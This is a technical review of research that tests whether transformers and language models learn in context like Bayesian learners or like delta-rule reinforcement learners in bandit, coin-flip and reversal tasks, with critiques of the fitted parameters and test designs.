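The fits to the casino transformers showed a positivity bias when one outcome was visible, a confirmation bias when both were, and no clear asymmetry on forced trials. Falling learning rates, habitual repetition and a useful asymmetry could each explain some of this. Godara's simulations and equations cover only the case with both outcomes visible, and the equations also assume equal odds, so applying Godara's explanation to all three patterns is an inference.

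The positivity bias is the least informative result because all three explanations predict it. Habit is especially plausible if steep discounting during training made the network stick with familiar machines. This tendency could then appear in a constant-rate fit as a weak response to losses.

When both outcomes are visible, falling learning rates are the simplest explanation. A well-trained network should pick the machine with more wins, and it will then switch less often over time even without any bias or habit. Repeating choices out of habit would not help in this task, although training might fail to remove a weak habit that reduces reward only slightly. An asymmetry would be useful only if choices were noisy or if something limited how the network can adjust its learning.

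A learner that treats free and forced outcomes identically could probably produce the same fitted rates, even though the forced trials look like the strongest evidence for a special way of learning from one's own choices. People show a similar difference between free and forced trials, with a bias specific to free choices in the four experiments described in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*.

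The reason is that forced trials covered both machines equally often. Suppose a fitted model has a rate of 0.4 for forced wins and 0.1 for forced losses, and both machines pay half the time. Forced trials then push both values up towards 0.8, so the gap between them does not grow. On free trials with only one outcome visible, the same asymmetry raises the value of the machine the player keeps choosing and leaves the other unchanged. An asymmetry therefore does much more on free trials than on forced trials to help the model reproduce a player who rarely switches. An extra learning rate for forced trials would improve the fit only slightly, so the BIC would favour the model without it.

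A Bayesian with falling learning rates, who gives every observation the same weight regardless of who chose the machine, could produce the symmetry on forced trials. So could a habitual player whose habit depends only on the player's own choices. A learner with a real confirmation bias could produce it too. If the learner gave extra weight to wins on its favourite machine and losses on the other, the two effects would tend to cancel in a model that separates forced outcomes only into positive and negative errors. The symmetry therefore doesn't establish that the network learns differently when it makes the choice itself.

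Researchers could test much of this inference by running an exact Bayesian learner through all three casino tasks, with the same odds and numbers of trials, and fitting the same delta rules with the same priors. If the learner's fits showed all three patterns, the published fits would not be evidence that the transformer updates asymmetrically. If they showed the first two but had clearly asymmetric rates on forced trials, the argument above would be wrong, and the transformer's result would be harder to explain without some role for choice.

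### A test with a third machine

Godara proposes an experiment to distinguish the learners by their payout estimates. After many trials with two machines that each pay half the time, a Bayesian's estimates are both close to 0.5. The estimates of a learner with constant rates and a confirmation bias are far apart, even though it may have made much the same choices. The experimenter then introduces a third machine, whose payout probability lies between the estimates that the two models predict for one of the old machines. The learner learns about the new machine separately, then chooses between it and that old one.

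With the rates used earlier, the biased learner values its favourite at about 0.8. After 24 trials, a Bayesian would typically value its own favourite at about 0.57. If the new machine pays 70% of the time, the Bayesian should prefer it and the biased learner should stay with its old favourite. Because this is the last choice, exploring has no value that could affect the comparison.

If the biased learner uses the same asymmetric rates to learn about the new machine, it will value a machine that pays 70% of the time at about 0.90. It would then also choose the new machine, and the test would fail. Forced trials might avoid this if the learner weighs forced wins and losses equally. With a language model, the experimenter could instead state the new machine's payout probability in the prompt. A small transformer trained only on pairs of machines would need new training with three, since otherwise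 its response to an unfamiliar option could have little to do with its estimates.

A player with accurate estimates but a strong habit of repeating its choices might also stay with its old favourite, and so look biased. A second comparison, between the neglected old machine and a new one that pays 30% of the time, would help tell the two apart. The biased learner should choose the new machine, because it values the neglected one at about 0.2. A Bayesian, which values the neglected machine at about 0.43, should choose that one instead. The habitual player should make the same choice as the Bayesian, because its estimates are accurate and it has no strong habit of choosing either machine.

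## Testing for Bayesian updating directly

The experiment with a third machine can distinguish a Bayesian learner from a learner with one particular bias, but a network might be neither. When a machine's odds are fixed, every Bayesian learner meets certain conditions that follow from the rules of probability, whatever its prior. Researchers can look for violations of these conditions without first guessing which algorithm to fit.

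High reward doesn't show that a network performs Bayesian updating, because reward depends on which machine a player picks, not on how the player arrived at its estimates. The near-optimal rewards of Mikulik and colleagues' bandit networks therefore leave open how those networks updated. A good prediction score is more informative but not decisive. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) states, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

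### The order of wins and losses

If the odds never change, a Bayesian's prediction depends on how many wins and losses it has seen, not on their order. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to show that any learner whose predictions define an exchangeable sequence makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over a fixed hidden probability.

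A delta rule with a constant rate fails this condition. In the earlier example with a rate of 0.3, swapping a win and a loss changed the estimate by 0.09, which is α², the difference between the weights of the last outcome and the one before it. Longer runs widen the gap. Ten wins followed by ten losses leave the estimate at 0.03, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.97, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior ends at 0.5 in both cases.

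The Bayesian learning rate of 1/(n + 3) falls at exactly the speed that gives every outcome the same final weight, so their order does not matter. If the rate falls more slowly, recent outcomes count for more, so order can matter even when the rate is falling.

Sensitivity to order is evidence against Bayesian updating only if the learner should expect fixed odds. A Bayesian network trained on machines whose odds drift should give recent outcomes more weight. Order can also matter when the odds are fixed but each outcome depends on the one before. For this case, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a weaker condition called Markov exchangeability, under which two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same outcome and contain the same transitions. Win-win-loss-win-loss and win-loss-win-win-loss are equally probable under this condition.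 Win-win-win-loss-loss has the same number of wins and losses but different transitions, so a Bayesian may treat it differently.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds that order may carry information when a learner chooses its own observations, as a bandit player does. This would be a problem if the history came from an expert who already knew which machine was best, but not if the player's choices depended only on earlier outcomes, because such choices reveal nothing further about the payouts.

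### The martingale property

A Bayesian should also not be able to predict which way its own estimate will move. If it expected the estimate to rise, it should have raised it already. This is the martingale property, which requires a learner's present prediction to equal the average of its own expected future predictions:

present prediction = Σ P(next outcome) × (prediction after that outcome)

Suppose a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior has seen one win, so it predicts another with probability 2/3. A win would raise the prediction to 3/4 and a loss would lower it to 1/2. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which equals the current prediction.

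Researchers test a network for Bayesian updating by letting it generate outcomes from its own predictions, feeding them back as if they were real, and checking whether its predictions drift on average. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished and a language model generates the outcomes for the rest. The generated outcomes add no new evidence, so on average they should not change the predicted success rate.

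A delta rule with a single constant rate passes the martingale test. If m is its estimated probability of a win, its expected prediction error under that estimate is zero, and so is its expected update. With different rates for wins (α⁺) and losses (α⁻), the expected update is m × (1 − m) × (α⁺ − α⁻), which is +0.075 for an estimate of 0.5 and rates of 0.4 and 0.1. The martingale test can therefore detect a delta rule with unequal rates, but detecting one with a single rate requires the order test.

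| Learner | Does order matter? | Do its own simulated outcomes shift its predictions on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that expects fixed odds | No | No |
| Bayesian that expects jumps to new random odds | Yes | Yes, towards the overall average |
| Delta rule, one constant rate | Yes | No |
| Delta rule, higher rate for wins | Yes | Yes, upwards |
| Learner that predicts 0.9 if wins lead, 0.1 if losses lead and 0.5 if tied | No | Yes |

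Simulated outcomes can also reveal a network's prior and posterior. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coin-flip sequences, with each coin's probability of a one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They had it continue a sequence many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. For a Bayesian learner, these shares are approximately draws from the posterior. The shares closely matched the uniform training distribution when there was no prompt, and the exact posterior when the prompt was 32 flips with five ones. This is stronger evidence than a match in single predictions, because two learners can give the same probability for the next flip but have different uncertainty about the coin's bias.

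### Transformers trained to pick the best machine

The most detailed tests on bandits concern decision-pretrained transformers, which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For each training example, a program draws a new bandit, generates a history of pulls and labels it with the bandit's best machine. The transformer learns to predict the label from the history. As with any log loss, the ideal output is the posterior probability that each machine is the best.

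When the trained network plays, it picks each machine with the probability it has assigned to that machine. Lee and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to Thompson sampling if the network fits its training distribution exactly.

One study tested a small transformer on bandits with five machines, whose payouts each varied around a fixed average. Over 500 pulls, the transformer lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling, which samples from a posterior, and another standard method, although it had not been trained to explore. This shows only that the network performs about as well as a posterior sampler, and doesn't establish that it computes a posterior internally.

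Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested the equivalence directly. They trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit. Gaussian bandits had five machines paying varying amounts, Bernoulli bandits had five machines that either paid or didn't, and linear bandits had ten machines whose average payouts depended on the same two hidden numbers. Besides the original design, they trained two variants that also predict rewards, which lets them simulate their own future. DPT′ predicts the best machine and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next pull and reward in histories of Thompson sampling.

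For the invariance test, Chen and colleagues altered a history without changing the number of pulls or the total reward of any machine. One alteration sorted the whole history from lowest reward to highest. The other replaced each machine's rewards with their average plus random noise, adjusted to preserve the total. They didn't use this second alteration on Bernoulli bandits, where rewards can only be 0 or 1. A posterior sampler that assumes fixed odds and a standard reward distribution should choose each machine with the same probability before and after either alteration. For every combination of network, bandit, alteration and history length, they averaged the change in the network's choice probabilities over 5,000 newly drawn bandits.

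All 168 invariance tests rejected the hypothesis of no average change. In the martingale tests, the researchers fixed one history for each setting, let the network continue it 5,000 times and checked whether its choice probabilities drifted. DPT′ failed all 80 of these tests, and GDPT failed 78. GDPT nevertheless lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling in the Gaussian bandits.

Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the original design and DPT′ so that they could not use order. They removed position information, let every step attend to every other, and averaged the results. Sorting then necessarily had no effect, but the networks still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

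### How large and how relevant are the violations?

Many of the p-values are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which shows that the average change is not zero but not that it is large. With 5,000 bandits, even a small change is easy to detect. Chen and colleagues' tables contain only p-values, but we can work back from them to a relative size, because the test statistic is

T² = N × d²

where N is 5,000 and d is the average change divided by its standard deviation across bandits, in the combination of machines where the change stands out most. For the original design, sorting 50 pulls in the Gaussian bandits gave p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹², which implies a d of about 0.32. The weakest rejection for that design, in the linear bandits, implies about 0.08. If choice probabilities typically change by 0.03 from one bandit to another, a d of 0.32 is an average change of about 0.01. If they typically change by 0.3, it is about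 0.1. The p-values cannot tell us which is closer.

The average can also hide most of the effect of order. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, all five machines have the same prior and the randomly generated histories treat them alike. If a network applied the same delta rule to each machine, sorting would change its choice probabilities in most histories, sometimes greatly. But no machine would gain on average, because the machines are interchangeable and the five changes must add up to zero, so this delta rule would pass the test. The networks failed because the alterations favoured particular machines on average, for instance by making machine 3 more likely overall. This departs from Bayesian updating, but not in the way a delta rule would.

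A better measure would keep opposite changes from cancelling. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) swaps two observations and measures the total variation distance between the predictions before and after, which is never negative. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) applies another such measure to a transformer that reads 20 examples in sequence and could respond to their order. Reordering the examples barely changed its predictions, which stayed close to the exact Bayesian ones.

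The altered histories are also unlike those in training. If a machine produces ten wins and ten losses, only one of the 184,756 possible orders has all the losses first. The replacement noise ranged from −1 to 1, giving it a standard deviation of about 0.58, against 0.3 for the real rewards. This makes no difference to a Bayesian that knows the noise level, but one that had to infer it would rightly treat the altered history as less informative. Training barely penalises errors on histories this rare, so a network could fail the test while updating almost perfectly on ordinary histories.

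Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their invariance result for the original design depends on the kind of rewards implicitly assumed in the network's predictions. They say that DPT′ and GDPT meet this requirement by construction because their reward outputs are Gaussian. That doesn't follow, because a network's next prediction can be Gaussian and still rest on an assumption that the odds drift.

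The martingale test on DPT′ has a more serious problem, because the network predicts the reward of the best machine, not of the machine it picks. In the earlier example, machine A pays 55% of the time, and machine B's payout probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability that B is better is 0.45. If simulated pulls of B pay half the time, as they should, that probability stays at 0.45 on average. But if B is the best machine, it pays 77.5% of the time on average. A simulated pull of B at that rate raises the probability that B is better to 0.59 on average, so a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the test even if every update were exactly Bayesian.

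GDPT is a fairer test because it learns to predict the next reward in a history. But it seems to compute its reward output in parallel with its choice output, without using the machine it has just picked as an input. If so, its simulated rewards would not properly match its simulated choices, which could also cause drift.

This martingale test suits posterior samplers, whose choice probabilities are posterior probabilities, but it does not suit every Bayesian player. With two pulls left in the example above, a Bayes-optimal player always tries B first, then plays B again only if it paid, which happens half the time. Its probability of choosing B falls from 1 to 0.5 on average, so it would fail the test despite using the best possible strategy. Schubert and colleagues trained the casino transformers for reward, so a researcher would need to test the models' estimates instead of their choices.

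### Martingale tests on language models

Chen and colleagues took the idea for their martingale test from Falck and colleagues, who had applied it to older language models, including Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, each model saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 or 100 more, and the researchers compared its behaviour with that of an exact Bayesian. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted. Most models also failed when the data were normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were short descriptions of patients.

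Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also pointed out that small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. A model that is nearly Bayesian at each step can therefore still fail over a long continuation, so failures over short continuations are stronger evidence against Bayesian updating.

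Later work has found drift mainly at the start. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilised. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, which became slightly too confident over the first few steps and then settled. Such drift can evidently occur even when training aims directly at the Bayesian answer.

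*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to language models that reason about a question. It checks whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief then moves, which should not happen if only new evidence drives the change.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating and measure how much worse they make predictions. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.020 bits per flip worse than exact Bayesian predictions, and the 14-billion-parameter version's were 0.011 bits worse. With few observations, the models were closer to the Bayesian than to a learner that predicts the observed share of each outcome. Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips. The order of the flips had no measurable effect on transformers without position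 information and a tiny effect on those with it.

These losses are small, but they do not rule out a delta rule, which was not among the alternatives. By a rough calculation, a constant learning rate of 0.06 would also lose about 0.02 bits per flip after 256 flips, while a rate of 0.3 would lose about 0.12. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is therefore evidence against a fast delta rule but not against a slow one.

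A network that fails one of these tests is not exactly Bayesian under the test's assumptions. It might be a Bayesian learner that expects the odds to change, a good approximation with small errors, or something else, so failure alone is not good evidence of a delta rule. A more specific test is to swap a neighbouring win and loss. If the network updates its estimate at a constant rate α, the swap should change the estimate by α² when they are the last two outcomes, and the change should shrink by a factor of 1 − α for each outcome that follows them. At α = 0.3, the change should be 0.09 for the last two outcomes and 0.015 for a pair with five outcomes after it. A Bayesian learner that expects steady drift could produce much the same pattern, so the network's training distribution matters. Finding the pattern in a network trained on fixed odds would be good evidence of a delta rule.

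## What the choices and predictions of language models show

It is hard to say what result a swap test should give for a pretrained language model. Its training text contains coin flips, gambling stories and game logs in unknown proportions, so nobody can write down the prior that a Bayesian version of it would have. Researchers can still fit models to its predictions and choices. The probability a language model assigns to the next outcome is its estimate, but when it picks a slot machine, researchers have to infer the estimate using a choice rule, and that inference can go wrong in many ways.

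### Predicting biased coins

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They took the models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to add up to 1. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias made little difference to the base models, which are trained only to predict text. These models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, did somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

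Example flips in the prompt improved the predictions more than statements did. Three flips clearly helped, but even with 100 flips the predictions did not fully match the coin's true odds. Larger models were no better at using the flips. In the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), the largest model was, if anything, slightly worse.

To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not match the models' predictions, but discounted counting matched them much better, in some cases almost perfectly. The table lists the fitted discount factors, the learning rate at which each filter settles (one minus the discount factor), and each filter's effective memory in flips.

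| Model | Discount factor | Settled learning rate | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.09 | 11.2 |

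Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, which fits the last three rows but not the first four. By a rough calculation, a discount factor just under 0.9 gives the smallest average squared error on this particular sequence, so the models in the last three rows discount old outcomes at about the right rate for the task. With a discount factor of 0.31, the estimate depends mostly on the latest outcome. A single tail lowers an estimate of 0.75 to 0.23, three heads in a row raise any estimate above 0.97, and swapping the last two outcomes, when they differ, changes the estimate by 0.48.

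They also conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is hard to accept for long sequences, because their filter discounts the prior along with earlier flips. At a discount factor of 0.88, the prior keeps 28% of its original weight after ten flips and practically none after 100. Forgetting better explains the errors that remain. A learner that remembers about eight flips can't estimate a coin's probability of heads precisely, however many flips it sees. For a fair coin, its estimate would typically be off by about 0.13.

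A discount factor below 1 is consistent with a Bayesian learner that expects the odds to change, as they did here. Such a learner might give earlier flips almost full weight during the first 50 flips and discount them quickly after the jump, and a single fitted factor would average over the two. Fitting each half of the sequence separately would help show whether the factor changes. There is some reason to expect that it does, because the small losses that Chlon and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B on coins with fixed odds correspond to a learning rate of at most about 0.06, lower than any in the table. But Qwen2.5-7B is a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

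### Discount factor or learning rate?

The discounted filter's learning rate is within a tenth of its settled value by the seventeenth flip for Llama-3.1-8B and by the second for the instruction-tuned Gemma. From then on, a constant-rate delta rule gives practically the same curve. The paper could therefore have described the same data as showing that language models follow the Rescorla-Wagner delta rule, with learning rates between 0.09 and 0.69.

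Papers in this literature differ in whether they describe language models as Bayesian or as reinforcement learners. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), for example, reports that a simple reinforcement learning algorithm approximates language models' choices in bandits well. For some pairs of learning algorithms, no experiment on choices could settle which description is right. Ostwald and colleagues prove that, in their bandit with linked machines, a Bayesian learner that counts outcomes and a delta rule with a suitably falling learning rate make identical decisions after every possible history. Data can show how the learning rate changes over time, but without evidence about what the model stores, whether to call the result Bayesian or reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste.

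Other Bayesian models also fit. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's held-out answers in tasks about adopting a persona.

### Dice and sudden shifts

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the approach to dice and continuous quantities. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on sequences of 100 observations in which either a die's most likely face changed after the fiftieth roll or the mean of a normal distribution jumped from 2 to −2. Every fitted discount factor was below 1, and they report that each model family discounted at a characteristic rate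 across the tasks.

That last finding is less tidy than it sounds, because the same discount factor means different things in the two tasks. Their filter raises the whole posterior to the power γ before each update. For a normal distribution, this multiplies the effective number of past observations by γ, and the learning rate settles at 1 − γ as before. For a die with an even prior, it discounts the rolls but leaves the prior intact, which amounts to six imaginary rolls at full strength. The learning rate then settles at

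1 / (6 + 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, the learning rate is 1/8 for the die and 1/2 for the normal distribution, so a model with the same γ in both tasks would learn four times as fast with the normal distribution. For the same reason, these factors can't be compared directly with those of Gupta and colleagues, whose filter discounts the prior.

Zhang, Yang and Wang also argue that the models are proficient discounted updaters. They split the error into the divergence between a model's predictions and the best-fitting filter, and the divergence between that filter and the true odds. The first part was typically below 13% of the total. But the second part is large for any learner, because even a perfect learner's predictions still reflect the old odds just after the shift. Including it in the total makes the first part look small. Kullback–Leibler divergences of this kind also don't generally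 add up to the total error. It would be more informative to measure how much better the filter fits the model's predictions than a delta rule or a Bayesian model of sudden jumps does.

The evidence from inside the models is also weak. Sorting one model's hidden states into two groups separated the observations before the shift from those after it. But the shift came exactly halfway, so a representation that merely drifted as the prompt grew would also split near that point. The paper also contradicts itself about attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of its input. Its introduction describes the quality of updating as decoupled from attention scores, but its results give a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and divergence from the filter. Gupta and colleagues found essentially no correlation between attention and how far a model's estimate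 was from the Bayesian one.

### Choices that hardly ever change

Wang, Ward and Zhang collected choice data by having GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek each play the Planet X and Planet Y game for 200 runs of 100 trips in every condition. Either both planets yielded gold on 25% of trips, or X did so on 75% and Y on 25%. The researchers repeated everything at four settings of the sampling parameters, which control how randomly a model picks its next word.

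The models almost always tried X first and soon hardly switched. When the planets were equally good and the setting was the least random, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 changed planets after 3% of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, the model spent 80% or more of its trips on one planet. When one planet was better, the models chose it on 95% to 98% of trips. This doesn't show that they learned, because the better planet was also the one they tended to try first, and a program that always answered X would have done at least as well.

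The fitted learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones, and the inverse temperature was at or near its cap of 5. Wang, Ward and Zhang say these values reveal the models' underlying strategies, which combine slow learning with near-deterministic choice.

A simple calculation shows why the learning rates can't be interpreted that way. Suppose gold counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Both estimated values start at 0, so neither can fall below 0, and a planet that pays 25% of the time has an estimated value of about 0.25. At the cap, the softmax rule then gives the favourite a probability of at most about 78%, but the language models repeated their choices around 97% of the time. So when the planets are equal, the fitted model predicts several times too much switching, and adjusting the learning rate can only partly compensate.

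A player that picks the same planet 100 times, whatever the outcomes, would appear to have a learning rate much like those of the language models, including the higher rate for the better planet. With β at 5, the learning rate that best fits its choices is, by a rough calculation, about 0.13 if the planet gives a reward 25% of the time and a little over 0.2 if it gives one 75% of the time. Both values fall inside the published ranges. They fit best because the model's estimate of the planet's value must climb quickly from 0 to explain the early repeats, then stay steady so that later failures don't make a switch look likely.

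The models did respond somewhat to outcomes. With equal planets, they started on X but ended up splitting their choices fairly evenly between X and Y across runs, so early failures must often have made them switch. However, in about two thirds of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs at the stricter settings, they never switched after a short warm-up, so the later trips contain almost no information about learning. Adding a term for habit, which Wang, Ward and Zhang suggest as a next step, would at least offer another explanation for the repetition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar case to the one from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a model that only repeats itself predicts choices in a reversal task reasonably well.

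Language models also seem to learn quickly when they predict and slowly when they choose. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama change their estimates drastically after a single coin flip, while chat models choosing between planets in a gambling task barely react to a failure. These are different models, so the results may not conflict, but a tendency to repeat the latest item of the relevant kind would produce both. Repeating the latest outcome in a list of flips looks like a very high learning rate, whereas repeating the latest planet in a list of trips looks like slow learning. A researcher could check this by showing a model a record of trips and asking for the probability that each planet will pay next. If those estimates respond strongly to failures while the choices do not, the slow learning is an artifact of fitting a learning-rate model to the choices.

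### When the better option keeps changing

The same researchers soon loosened the cap in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 made 250 trips per run while the odds of the two planets moved between 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet (normally the better one) on seven of its last ten trips, or after 16 trips at the latest. The three states came in a fixed cycle in one condition and in random order in the other. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times.

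DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after less than 4% of losses, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash after 21% to 24%, compared with about 50% for people. This rigidity is visible in the raw choices, so it doesn't depend on which model one fits, and it hurt performance here. The winning probabilities of the two planets always added up to 1, so random choices would have won 125 trips on average. On the fixed cycle, DeepSeek-V3.2 won 84, GPT-5.2 won 120, and Gemini-3-Flash won 126. All three did better when the order was random.

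The researchers fitted two versions of the delta rule, both with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The second version also updated the value of the planet the language model had not chosen, as if that planet had produced the opposite outcome. Another parameter set the strength of this update.

| Model and schedule | Basic version: gains / losses | β | Extended version: gains / losses | β |
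|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.42 / 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.14 / 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 0.25 / 0.26 | 7.4 | 0.37 / 0.14 | 4.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 0.25 / 0.26 | 8.5 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.20 / 0.12 | 5.9 | 0.26 / 0.08 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 0.18 / 0.11 | 7.0 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 3.8 |

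Gemini-3-Flash appears to learn equally from gains and losses in the basic version, but more than twice as much from gains with one more parameter. DeepSeek-V3.2's learning rate for gains depends heavily on the schedule in the basic version and hardly at all in the extended one. Both versions are fitted to the same choices, so at least one of these descriptions is wrong, and a fit that included habit might change the numbers again. Wins and losses are coded here as +1 and −1, which doubles the gap between values, so an inverse temperature of 8.5 corresponds to 17 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it more likely that the earlier cap of 5 distorted the fits.

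Wang, Ward and Zhang are more cautious this time. They call the parameters "model-implied process descriptors" and warn that a delta rule in a task with reversals partly mixes up gradual learning with detecting a change. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shows both in the same task. In some sessions, after a single error following a reversal, language models' accuracy rose to about 80% on the next trial, as though they had worked out that all the rules had flipped together. In other sessions they relearned each rule gradually, so a single learning rate fitted across all the sessions would not describe either kind.

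*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fits a decay rule, rather than a delta rule, to GPT, Claude and Gemini on the Iowa Gambling Task. Under this rule, the value of every option fades from trial to trial. Because an option's value can fall without any new outcome, the rule's parameters are not interchangeable with a delta rule's learning rate.

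### Effects of post-training

Almost all the choice experiments used chat models, so the fitted parameters may reflect post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, as much as learning from text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared how well base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The post-trained versions were almost always worse. The average effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of training, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

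The main results affect how to interpret a learning-rate model, although they don't involve one. If post-training only made models more decisive, a fit could capture the change with a higher inverse temperature. The option with the highest probability would stay the same, so it would match people's choices as often as before. Binz, Akata and colleagues found that it matched less often, so decisiveness can't be the whole difference. But their average covers many tasks besides bandits, and it doesn't show whether the learning rate, habit or something else accounts for the rest.

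The evidence on how chat and instruction tuning affect learning rates is mixed. Schubert and colleagues found a larger gap between fitted rates for wins and losses in the chat versions of Llama-2, but *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* reports preliminary evidence that biases can appear without such tuning. Zhang, Yang and Wang report that instruction-tuned models discount old evidence more strongly. In the coin experiments, this was true of Gemma and Llama, but the tuned Mistral-7B discounted old evidence less, with a discount factor of 0.91 compared with 0.69 before tuning. Three pairs of models, including one exception, are too few to establish a general effect.

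### Reasoning before choosing

A model that writes out its reasoning can tally past rewards, which a single forward pass may not do. In one sample answer in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek averages rewards of 5 and 12 from one machine, compares the result with a single reward of 10 from the other, and picks the second machine. A plain average gives the nth reward a learning rate of 1/n, so the written calculation does not use a constant learning rate. In another sample, Gemini chooses the machine with the lower average because it has tried that machine less often.

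Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a Kalman filter to the choices of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models with and without such reasoning. They fixed the filter's noise and drift at the true values, so any effect of reasoning could appear only in the choice rule, which had terms for value, uncertainty and repetition, and not in the learning rate. In ten-round games with two machines, models that reasoned generally chose less randomly and favored uncertain options more, in some cases as much as people did or more. With four machines whose payouts drifted, they still explored uncertain options much less effectively than people did.

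For GPT-4o-mini without reasoning, a choice rule that used only estimated values gave the actual choices a typical probability of 0.68, and a rule that also used uncertainty did no better. Including uncertainty in the rule raised the probability from 0.70 to 0.84 for o3-mini at high reasoning effort and from 0.70 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. The usual delta-rule fit has no uncertainty term, so it probably suits reasoning models less well than the older models on which it became popular.

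Zhang, Wang and colleagues also fitted their model to the choices of three algorithms that they knew it did not describe: Thompson sampling, an algorithm that adds a bonus to machines it has tried less often, and one that usually picks the machine with the highest average reward but occasionally picks at random. Most of the fitted parameters were sensible. The second algorithm, for example, showed a strong attraction to uncertainty. But all three also appeared to have a tendency to repeat their choices, which none of them has. The researchers therefore treat the fit as a projection of behaviour onto interpretable parameters and do not assume that the model's process produced the behaviour.

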